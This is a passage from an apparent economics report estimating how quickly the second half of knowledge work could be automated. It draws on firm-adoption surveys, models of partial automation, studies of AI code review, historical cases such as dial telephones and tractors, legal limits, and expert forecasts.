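Even if chips and robots were cheap and plentiful, people would keep doing a task until some firm handed it to a machine. That delay can last decades, but a long delay doesn't necessarily make the second half of automation slow. As the example near the beginning showed, a delay that is the same for every task leaves the time between the halfway point and the end unchanged. Going from half to all of knowledge work automated takes

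T + (L_end − L_half) years,

where T is the time AI needs to become able to do the second half, L_half is how long firms take to hand over tasks at the halfway point, and L_end is how long they take with the last tasks. Suppose T is five years and L_half is eight.

| Firms' delay with the last tasks | Time from half to all automated |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 0 years |
| 8 years | 5 years |
| 20 years | 17 years |

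In the first row, firms become so much quicker to hand over tasks to AI that they hand over the whole second half at once. The time to full automation therefore depends on whether firms hand over the last tasks faster or more slowly than the middle ones.

### What a firm has to do

An insurer that could let AI settle water damage claims has to complete several steps before anyone stops doing the work.

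| Step | What the insurer has to do | What AI could do to shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of it | Find out that AI can settle these claims, and believe it | Settle a thousand old claims as a demonstration |
| Connect data and systems | Link an old claims database, emailed photographs and the payment system | Write most of the connecting software |
| Reorganise work | Decide who handles exceptions, and retrain or dismiss claims adjusters | Draft the plans, though managers and staff have to agree to them |
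| Check output | Compare AI's decisions with the adjusters' for some months | Review other AI systems' decisions, though rare mistakes take many claims to show up |
| Settle liability | Agree with the software supplier and the regulator who pays for wrong refusals | Very little |
| Win over customers | Persuade policyholders to accept a decision that no person made | Explain decisions patiently at any hour |

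AI can shorten the first two steps most, because they consist of knowledge work that it already does fairly well. It could also rewrite every adjuster's job description in a minute, but managers might still disagree for a year about which departments should shrink.

The insurer has to do some of this work only once. After it has connected AI to the claims database for water damage, it can use the same connection for storms and theft, and the contract with the supplier can cover those too. This is a reason to expect shorter delays in the second half.

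Firms start with the tasks that are easiest to hand over to AI, so the tasks left at the halfway point will include many where mistakes have serious consequences or customers object. Radiology gives some idea of how long it can take to hand over such tasks. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, the American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products that the US regulator has cleared, but radiologists still check the findings against the patient's history and sign the report.

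### How many firms use AI

In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, 24.6% said they had used AI in the past two weeks in the round that ended on 4 October 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable, because the Bureau used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

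Large firms are much more likely to use AI than smaller ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charts the Census Bureau's October release, in which 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. The share of firms using AI therefore understates the share of people who work at such firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the start of 2026, and that these firms had 32% of all employees.

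If adoption follows a logistic curve at the pace of those eleven months, half of firms will use AI around the end of 2028. From there, reaching 90% would take another 4.4 years, and reaching 99% about nine. A sudden acceleration would probably appear first in firms' plans, which have become quite accurate. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and by the second quarter of 2026 just over 21% were, according to a government study that TechInformed describes. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) shows no sign of a jump in these plans as of May, when 20% to 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months.

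These figures count a firm as a user even if only one employee asks a chatbot to polish an email. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of the firms used AI. That differs from the Census figure probably because the surveys covered different mixes of firms and worded their questions differently. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, about 4% of a 40-hour week. Nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three.

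Small firms show a similar gap between using AI and relying on it. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,473 business owners who had attended a Goldman Sachs training programme. Of these, 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. Owners who sign up for such a programme are probably keener on new technology than most, so 15% may be too high for small firms as a whole.

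AI is used for far less than half of knowledge work. The adoption curve for firms is weak evidence of how fast each firm will hand its tasks over to AI, and firms can stop before they have handed over everything.

### When it pays to keep a person

A firm may stop because the last part of a task costs too much to automate. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, model a firm that chooses how accurate an AI system to use. Its total cost for a task is

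w × (1 − δ × r(a)) + κ(a),

where w is what it costs to have people do the whole task and δ is the part that AI could in principle take over. A system of accuracy a takes over a fraction r(a) of that part and costs κ(a) to build and run.

Li and colleagues calculate r by measuring work as the uncertainty that someone has to resolve. Suppose a zoologist has to identify an animal from 500 equally likely species, and AI narrows the list to ten. If no error is acceptable, AI has done 1 − ln 10 / ln 500 = 63% of the work. In practice people make mistakes too, so AI only has to match their usual error rate for r to reach one.

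Each improvement in accuracy costs more than the one before. By the paper's estimates for image recognition, a small AI system saves 80% of the labour on a task with two possible answers. Using four times as much data and 100 times as much training computation raises that to 91%. With 500 possible answers, the same increase takes the saving from 35% to 75%. The firm then has three possible outcomes:

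- It automates nothing if even a basic system costs more than it saves.
- It automates part of the task if, at some point, better accuracy would cost more than the labour it replaces.
- It automates the whole task if AI reaches the workers' own accuracy while improvements still pay for themselves.

Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 tasks that depend on sight, such as inspecting luggage or counting wildlife. They asked 3,778 people familiar with the occupations how often workers make mistakes and combined the answers with data on wages and firm sizes. The table gives the results as shares of the pay for the visual part of these tasks.

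| Who shares an AI system | Full automation | Partial automation | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm builds its own | 2.4% | 8.4% | 89.2% |
| All firms in the economy share one | 95.8% | 3.8% | 0.4% |

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their results support this only when each firm builds its own system. When all firms share the development costs, full automation is cheapest in almost all cases. They treat the shared case as an upper bound, but companies already sell the same language model to customers in every industry, which is closer to sharing costs than to each firm building its own system. Firms still can't share the cost of connecting the model to their own data.

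Falling prices have the same effect as sharing. Suppose having people do all of a task costs $100,000 a year, and AI costs $1,000 a year divided by the share of the task still left to people. The cheapest split leaves people 10% and costs $20,000, half for wages and half for AI. Leaving them 5% or 20% costs $25,000. If the price of AI falls to a quarter, the cheapest split leaves people 5%. If the price fell fourfold every year, people's share would halve every year and go from 10% to 1% in 3.3 years.

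In this example some work always remains, because perfection is infinitely expensive. In the paper's model, however, AI only has to match a worker's accuracy, so a large enough fall in price leads to full automation. Li and colleagues agree that falling costs will make more tasks worth automating, but expect people and AI to keep sharing many tasks. They could be right if prices stop falling or if displaced workers accept much lower wages. Otherwise, the cost of accuracy seems more likely to delay automation of the last part of a task by some years than to prevent it permanently.

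The estimates cover only computer vision, and the visual work worth automating accounts for less than 4% of all US pay even in the shared case. The model also leaves out the cost of working out when a person is needed.

### People as reviewers

If a lawyer needs five hours to write a contract and one to check it, AI that writes it instantly makes her six times as productive. Better AI writing can't make her any faster unless she spends less time checking. Software companies reached this point before most others because AI already writes much of their code.

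*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The chief measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues review before accepting them. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers compared how each developer's output changed after they began using AI with how output changed over the same months for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

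Pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times the level of early 2025. Part of that rise may have had other causes, so the main estimate of AI's effect is a factor of 1.46. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept growing with experience. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so these gains are probably close to the best a firm could have achieved at the time.

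Because the company also had more active developers, the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold. The company kept up mainly by having AI review pull requests.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

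The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of changes tripled, so the number of unreviewed changes rose about ninefold. Reviewers approved many of the others without comment. Yet the share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, and neither did the share of fixes made soon after AI-written changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that these measures miss security holes and code that becomes hard to maintain. A company can therefore remove much of a review bottleneck within a year, although it may take longer to find out whether quality suffered.

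AI tools have so far increased the amount of code developers write much more than the amount of software they release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier, using data on more than 100,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from those that complete lines of code to agents that work alone.

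| Measure | Change after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times, or 180% more |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Released versions of software | 1.3 times, or 30% more |

The gain shrinks as the measure gets closer to a finished product. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the people who still review and release software, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. At that value, the earlier formula for free tasks implies that output would rise by only 26% if AI did half of the work for free. Their model arranges tasks in a sequence, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that releases could rise by only 30% even if AI had taken over a large part of the work.

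A further bottleneck comes after release. More new apps have appeared in most of the large app stores since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether many of the additional apps are poor or people need time to find them. Their data also exclude most of the software that companies write for themselves. An earlier generation of tools shows a milder form of the same pattern. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this raised developers' output by 3.6%.

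*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a disagreement among developers about human review of code. Some see it as the obstacle to AI's promised gains, while others want a person to remain accountable at every step. One company, StrongDM, has instructed its AI agents that people must not review code. Most firms probably won't go that far while AI still makes mistakes that AI reviewers miss. But reviewing is knowledge work too, and if AI becomes as good at it as people are, the only remaining reason to keep a human reviewer will be that someone has to be accountable for mistakes.

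### Decades or years

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between new AI methods, the products that use them, and the changes that people and organisations make to benefit from them. Methods can improve within months, but the other two stages move at the pace of human institutions, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the full economic effects to take decades.

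Electricity is one example. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came roughly forty years after the first power stations, once owners had rebuilt their factories around the flow of materials and given each machine its own motor. Managers also had to learn to run these factories, and better generators could not replace that learning.

They also argue that safety concerns slow adoption wherever mistakes are serious. A widely used American tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed about two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Hospitals that have had such an experience will reasonably want long trials before they trust the next system.

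Those who expect faster diffusion point out that AI needs no new wiring. Generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, according to research cited in Chicago Booth Review. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such comparisons are based on how many people have tried AI, without accounting for how little they use it. Surveys found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The executives' 1.5 hours a week suggest that the objection was still fair in early 2026.

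The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a better argument for speed in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI to become a "drop-in remote worker" that joins a company like a new employee, with an email account and access to the usual software. Firms have to redesign their work around today's AI tools, but they already know how to add a new colleague. They might therefore still be adapting to weaker systems when the stronger ones arrive, and could skip much of the remaining redesign. In the formula at the start of this section, L_end would be far smaller than L_half, and much of the second half of automation could happen just as the first half finishes.

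AI could also spread through new firms, without old ones having to change. In a study of one company by He and colleagues, adopting AI raised output by 44% in collections of code started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% estimate is statistically uncertain. If the same holds for whole organisations, a new competitor built around AI could take an established firm's customers before that firm has finished reorganising. This works quickly in software and advertising but takes longer in banking or hospitals, where a newcomer needs licences and years to earn trust.

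People in the industry also disagree. Jack Clark of Anthropic told NPR that he expects AI to keep improving very fast but to enter the economy more slowly than people think. Narayanan and Kapoor seem right about the present, and about work where errors can kill. Their case is weaker for ordinary office work in the second half, because none of the technologies in their historical examples could help with its own introduction. The software company above rebuilt its review process in less than a year, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that organisations need decades to adapt.

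### Telephone exchanges and farm horses

Two older technologies, automatic telephone exchanges and tractors, went from half to nearly full adoption, so they show how long that stage can take. In the Bell System, AT&T's American telephone network, operators originally connected every call by hand. An automatic exchange opened in Indiana in 1892, but Bell didn't begin its own changeover until 1919. On American farms, tractors replaced horses and mules, whose number peaked at nearly 27 million around 1918.

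| | Start | Half replaced | Nearly all replaced | From half to nearly all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell telephones with dial service | 1919 | About 1936 | 97% in 1960 | About 24 years |
| Horses and mules on US farms | About 1918 | About 1942 | 88% in 1960 | About 18 years |

About a third of Bell's telephones had dial service in 1930, 60% in 1940 and three quarters in 1950. A logistic curve through the first two figures would have reached 97% only in the second half of the 1960s. Bell got there somewhat sooner, despite the Second World War, but it did not close its last manual exchange, on an island off California, until 1978, more than forty years after half of its telephones had dial service.

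James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross (2021), in *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation*, explain that AT&T took so long to automate one task, connecting calls, because it had to adapt almost every other part of its business. Everything from billing to telephone numbers had grown up around the operators' switchboards. Automatic exchanges also paid off first in large cities, and became worthwhile in small towns only when the equipment got cheaper. Similarly, small firms in the model of partial automation can't justify an AI system of their own.

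Farmers who bought early tractors still needed horses, because the tractors could plough but could not weed between rows of growing maize or cotton without crushing the plants. International Harvester's Farmall, introduced in 1924, was narrow and high enough for this job. Once a tractor could do nearly everything, a farmer could sell the last horses and use the land that had grown their feed. Mechanizing the final tasks therefore brought a large saving, which made it more attractive. The same could happen in an office that has to keep a whole department for the few cases AI can't handle.

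Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, argue that farmers bought tractors roughly when it became profitable, after decades in which tractors improved and farm wages were low. This report counts work as automatable only if the machines cost no more than what they replace, so on their view much of the apparent delay came before the work was automatable. Some of today's apparent delay in using AI may have the same explanation.

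AI's second half could be much faster than Bell's or the farmers', so neither case is a forecast for AI. Bell had to build every exchange and change the telephones connected to it, and farmers had to buy a machine that cost a large part of a year's income, during a depression. A firm that has already done the other work can extend an AI system to a thousand more employees in an afternoon.

Other differences point the opposite way. Dial telephones and tractors each replaced one kind of work, while the second half of knowledge work contains thousands. Bell's figures also overstate how much it had automated, because dialling passed some of the operators' work to callers, who could not dial long-distance calls themselves until the 1950s. Tractors replaced horses, which could not vote or strike as workers can. Both technologies are also known successes, and a fair sample would include some that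 stopped halfway. Still, the two cases show that a second half need not take much longer than the first, even when old equipment is durable and organisations resist.

### Work reserved for people

Some work will stay with people after AI can do it because the law requires a person. Rules of this kind in force in 2026 include the following:

- Illinois has banned AI therapy since August 2025. Licensed therapists may use AI for paperwork, but not to make therapeutic decisions.
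- In California, only a doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse to cover a treatment on the grounds that it is medically unnecessary.
- American airliners need two pilots, although the autopilot does most of the flying.
- People in the European Union have a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that a computer makes alone, such as refusing a loan.

US copyright law protects only works with a human author, so a publisher that wants to stop others from copying a novel has a reason to pay a novelist.

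These rules differ in how much human work they preserve. Two pilots have to be on the aircraft for the whole flight, but approving a decision may take a person very little time. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work. Cigna disputed the report. If such approvals satisfy the law, machines can do nearly all of the work on a task that still legally requires a person.

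Legislators can also change their minds. Britain inherited the European rule on automated decisions and relaxed it in 2025, the same year Illinois passed its ban. This makes laws hard to predict, but they are most likely to survive where voters agree with them or a well-organised profession benefits. About a fifth of employed Americans need or hold an occupational licence, which gives professional bodies influence over much of the work that AI does not yet do.

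Customers may want a person to do the work even where no law requires it. Computers have beaten the world's best chess players since the 1990s, but people still watch human champions. Simon Friis and James Riley (2025), in *Performance or Principle*, asked American adults about 940 occupations. Respondents supported automating 30% of them with the AI of the time, and 58% if AI did the work better and at lower cost. They considered automation morally wrong in only 12%, including care work, therapy and religious leadership.

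Much of today's resistance may therefore fade as AI improves, and people often accept in practice what they reject in a survey. If resistance persisted in 12% of occupations, and those occupations accounted for 12% of wages, automation would stop at 88% of all work. An economy that had already automated half its work would then have 38 percentage points left to automate instead of 50. With evenly spaced tasks and a constant pace, that would take about a quarter less time, and people would still do the remaining 12% of the work.

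## What forecasters expect

The large surveys of AI experts don't include a question about how long the second half of automation will take, and the closest questions cover other intervals. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has a question on the time from weakly general AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked AI researchers about the period after the second half of automation ends, when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answers were a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession two years into that period, and a 60% chance thirty years into it.

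### Why two dates don't give an interval

Subtracting the median date for half automation from the median date for full automation can give a misleading estimate of the time between them, as an example with three invented forecasters shows.

| Forecaster | Half automatable | All automatable | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2027 | 2030 | 3 years |
| B | 2030 | 2060 | 30 years |
| C | 2045 | 2050 | 5 years |
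| Median | 2030 | 2050 | 5 years |

The median forecast dates for automating half of knowledge work and for automating all work are 20 years apart, but the median forecaster expects five years between them. The five-year figure can be calculated only if the same people forecast both dates.

Averages don't have this problem, because the average interval always equals the difference between the average dates. But a few extreme answers can dominate an average. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers AI researchers gave in 2023 when asked how many years it would take to reach an even chance that machines could do every occupation. The median answer was 70 years, and the average was 784,000 years.

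Anthropic's August 2026 survey, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to showing when half of knowledge work might be automated. It reports how much of their current work people expect AI to be able to do by 2030. Over half of Anthropic's staff expect at least 80%, compared with 5% of US workers. The average answers were 75% among 1,334 staff and 28% among US workers, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*.

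Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to do half of their own work before 2030, while the average US worker expects this later for theirs. Many of the staff do software work, which AI already does well, and their employer sells AI. The published results don't include a date for when AI could do all of a person's work. Researchers could calculate each person's interval between half and all by asking the same people for both dates.

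### All tasks or all occupations

Since 2016, AI Impacts, the research project behind the survey by Grace and colleagues, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Some respondents estimate when machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, while others estimate the same for every *occupation*. The table gives the years by which respondents as a group saw an even chance of each.

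| Survey | Respondents | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations. AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The two dates come from a report on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The researchers responded in December 2024, so even the newest answers predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

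Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both groups read the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Both also had to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ so much, but they point to two other differences between the questions. One is that only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This assumption probably explains little of the gap. In Adamczewski's reanalysis, the group asked about occupations put the chance at 20% by about 2051, while the group asked about tasks put it at just over 50%. The assumption alone could account for that difference only if respondents thought there was about a 60% chance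 of a disruption that stopped progress.

The other difference seems more important. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work is likely to give a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task". People may also imagine a task as short and well defined, and remember the messy parts of work only when they think about a whole job. If so, the later dates contain some information about the hardest work, although nobody can say how much.

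*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, also attributes the gap to wording. But it describes the first question as being about machines that can do "most human professions" as well as a typical person. That would be a much easier goal than doing every task, and would make the gap look more reasonable than it is.

Even small changes in the form of a question affect forecasts. Some respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks, and others gave probabilities for fixed years. The first group's answers implied an even chance after 17 years, and the second group's after 34. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the progress needed for human-level AI in their own field had happened since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same pace, the median field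 would get there in 19 years. This is close to the survey's 24 years for all tasks and far from its 93 years for all occupations, but it assumes that the last part of the work is no harder than the rest.

These wording effects are as large as many estimates of the interval itself. If another survey put the halfway point in 2035, the second half would take seven years based on the 2024 answers to the question about tasks, and 63 years based on the answers to the question about occupations.

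Adamczewski recommends combining the answers about tasks with those about occupations. For the 2023 survey, this gives a 20% chance of full automation being feasible by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He found that six of seven articles that cited the survey's dates mentioned only the earlier one, for tasks, so a combined figure would at least make selective quotation harder. But it is a compromise between two contradictory answers. Respondents also disagreed widely. When asked about all occupations, many put the probability for 2100 near zero and many others put it near 100%, so few held a view close to the group's date of 2116.

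The sample has weaknesses too. Only about 10% of the people invited to the 2024 survey replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents. If those researchers share the expectations of Anthropic's staff, including more of them would make the forecast dates earlier.

### Economists and superforecasters

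The Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities conducted a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes two of the scenarios for 2030:

- With moderate progress, AI can run partly autonomous research laboratories, write high-quality novels and complete complex projects under supervision. The economists gave this an average probability of 47%.
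- With rapid progress, AI can do years of research in days and act as independently as a chief executive. They gave this 14%, which leaves 39% for other outcomes.

If AI progress is rapid, the economists surveyed expect 59.3% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2030, compared with 61.9% at the time of the survey. They also expect economic growth in the fastest scenario to reach rates last seen around the Second World War (Chivers 2026, *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*).

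AI that could run a company could probably do well over half of knowledge work. Yet the economists expect only about 4% of the labour force to leave by 2030, perhaps because firms would have had little time to put such AI to use. Displaced workers might also find other jobs, or keep looking for one, and so remain in the labour force. The 59.3% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much work the economists expect machines to have taken over.

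The Forecasting Research Institute also regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters. In April and May 2026, panelists estimated when AI would be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This threshold is close to all knowledge work being automatable, but it sets a higher standard of quality. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Both dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100. Panelists gave a median probability of 80% that most panelists will agree it has arrived by then, so the dates would be somewhat later without that assumption.

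Portfolio reports that in an earlier round, the panel's experts expected AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030. This figure is very little help in estimating how long the second half of automation would take, because it counts hours in which people use AI, while the 100% figure for 2050 describes what AI can do without them. A straight line between these two different quantities would pass 50% around 2038, 12 years before reaching 100%.

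### Erdil's case for 20 years

Individual forecasters usually explain their reasoning, so readers can check what their dates depend on. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (April 2025), Erdil gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work, and a 30% chance that it would take only ten.

Erdil starts by estimating how much money AI would earn if it did all remote work. Labour receives about 60% of US GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, so Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in such jobs. The US economy is about a quarter of the world's, which suggests $30 trillion worldwide. He reduces this to $20 trillion because poorer countries have fewer remote jobs. He then calculates when the revenue of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, would reach that level.

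At the growth rate of the time, Nvidia would have taken seven to eight years to double its revenue the roughly seven times required. But its revenue had recently been rising by a roughly fixed amount each quarter, and at that pace the doublings would take centuries. Erdil thinks the most plausible path lies between these two, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles. He compares it with the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew far more slowly.

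Erdil doesn't estimate the time from half to full automation, but his argument implies an estimate. If AI earns as much for each task as people did, it would earn $10 trillion from half of remote work, and automating the other half would be the last doubling. When growth slows by 30% per doubling, each doubling takes about 1.43 times as long as the one before (1 / 0.7), so the last of the seven doublings takes about a third of the total time.

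| How revenue grows | Time to automate all remote work | Last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles about once a year | 7–8 years | About 1 year |
| Growth slows by 30% per doubling | About 20 years | 6–7 years |
| Rises by $80 billion a year | About 250 years | About 125 years |

The $20 trillion threshold is probably too high. Firms use AI partly because it is cheaper than people, so AI could do all remote work for much less than the workers were paid. If it cost a tenth as much, the threshold would be $2 trillion, and Nvidia's revenue would have had to double fewer than four times to reach it. Growth also hasn't yet slowed as Erdil expected. The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025.

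In response to the point about cost, Erdil argues that AI's advantage shrinks as it takes on harder work. He estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at a research task that takes many steps. He therefore expects AI to need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces. In 20 years, $10 trillion a year would buy chips that perform 10^26 operations a second, about ten times his estimate for all human brains combined.

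By his own reasoning, though, computing capacity should be compared with the brains of remote workers only. A billion of these brains, at 10^15 operations a second each, would perform 10^24 operations a second, about 250 times what Nvidia's data centre chips could perform at the end of 2024. If the chips' capacity tripled every year, it would match the brains in about five years. Capacity may well grow more slowly, and not all of it would be available for remote work, but the comparison supports a wait of 20 years only if growth slows a great deal.

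Erdil also doubts that AI research alone can speed up progress much. He thinks a researcher's job is about as hard to automate as other remote work, and that progress needs more data and more chips for experiments as well as more researchers. He gives only about a 10% chance that, within ten years, algorithms will improve ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubles. He admits his arguments on this point are not very strong. In his view, a large acceleration can begin only after AI has automated much of the economy.

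### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects the acceleration to start much earlier, in software. It forecasts a milestone called the "automated coder", which an AI company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

That doesn't mean people have nothing left to do. Suppose a company's engineers produce 100 units of software without AI, AI produces 150 without the engineers, and together they produce 400. If the company had to choose between them, it would keep the AI, but losing the engineers would cut its output by more than half.

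The group expects a short interval after that because faster engineering would help the company automate the rest of AI research, and the automated researchers would quickly develop AI that can do all other knowledge work. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives less than a year after superhuman programming.

In early 2026 the group's forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland concluded that the length of task AI can complete was growing faster than they had thought, and they shortened their estimates of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Going from tasks of 16 hours to tasks of 2,000 hours, about a working year, takes seven doublings. That is a little over three years at 5.5 months per doubling, and two years and four months at 4 months. The revision moves the forecast for the automated coder earlier, but it provides no evidence about how long the later steps take.

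In a survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent saw an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years if AI did nearly all research and development. Other forecasters are more doubtful about the near future. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a pilot study of whether six years of AI progress could soon happen in two. Experts in AI forecasting gave this a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters gave it 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

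The step from automated coding to automated research seems to me the least certain, because an automated coder might still need people to decide what to build. If Erdil is right that research is no easier to automate than other remote work, AI could do most other knowledge jobs by the time it could do all AI research. Little of the second half would then remain, so it might be fairly short even without an intelligence explosion. Forecasters who disagree by decades about the date of full automation may therefore disagree much less about how long the second half takes.

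The table compares the main forecasts. None of them starts exactly when AI can do half of knowledge work.

| Source | Made in | Starting point | End point | Interval or date | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, question on tasks | 2023 | Date of survey | Machines can do every task | Even chance by 2047 | Respondents think of separate tasks |
| Grace and colleagues, question on occupations | 2023 | Date of survey | Machines can do every occupation | Even chance by 2116 | Respondents think of whole jobs, including the hardest |
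| Portfolio, on the latest AI Impacts survey | 2024 | Date of survey | Every task, or every occupation | Even chance by 2042, or by 2098 | The same difference in wording |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2026 | Date of survey | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | Such AI arrives before 2100 |
| Erdil | 2025 | Date of forecast | AI can do all remote work | About 20 years | AI revenue growth slows as revenue rises |
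| AI Futures Project, in *AI 2027* | 2025 | AI surpasses people at programming | Superintelligence | Less than a year | AI greatly speeds up its own research |
| Davidson | 2023 | AI can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI can readily do all of them | Even chance of less than 3 years | The last tasks need about 10,000 times as much effective compute |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast simulation | 2026 | Machines do about four fifths of all tasks | Machines do nearly all tasks | Several decades | Automation continues at the computer industry's past pace |
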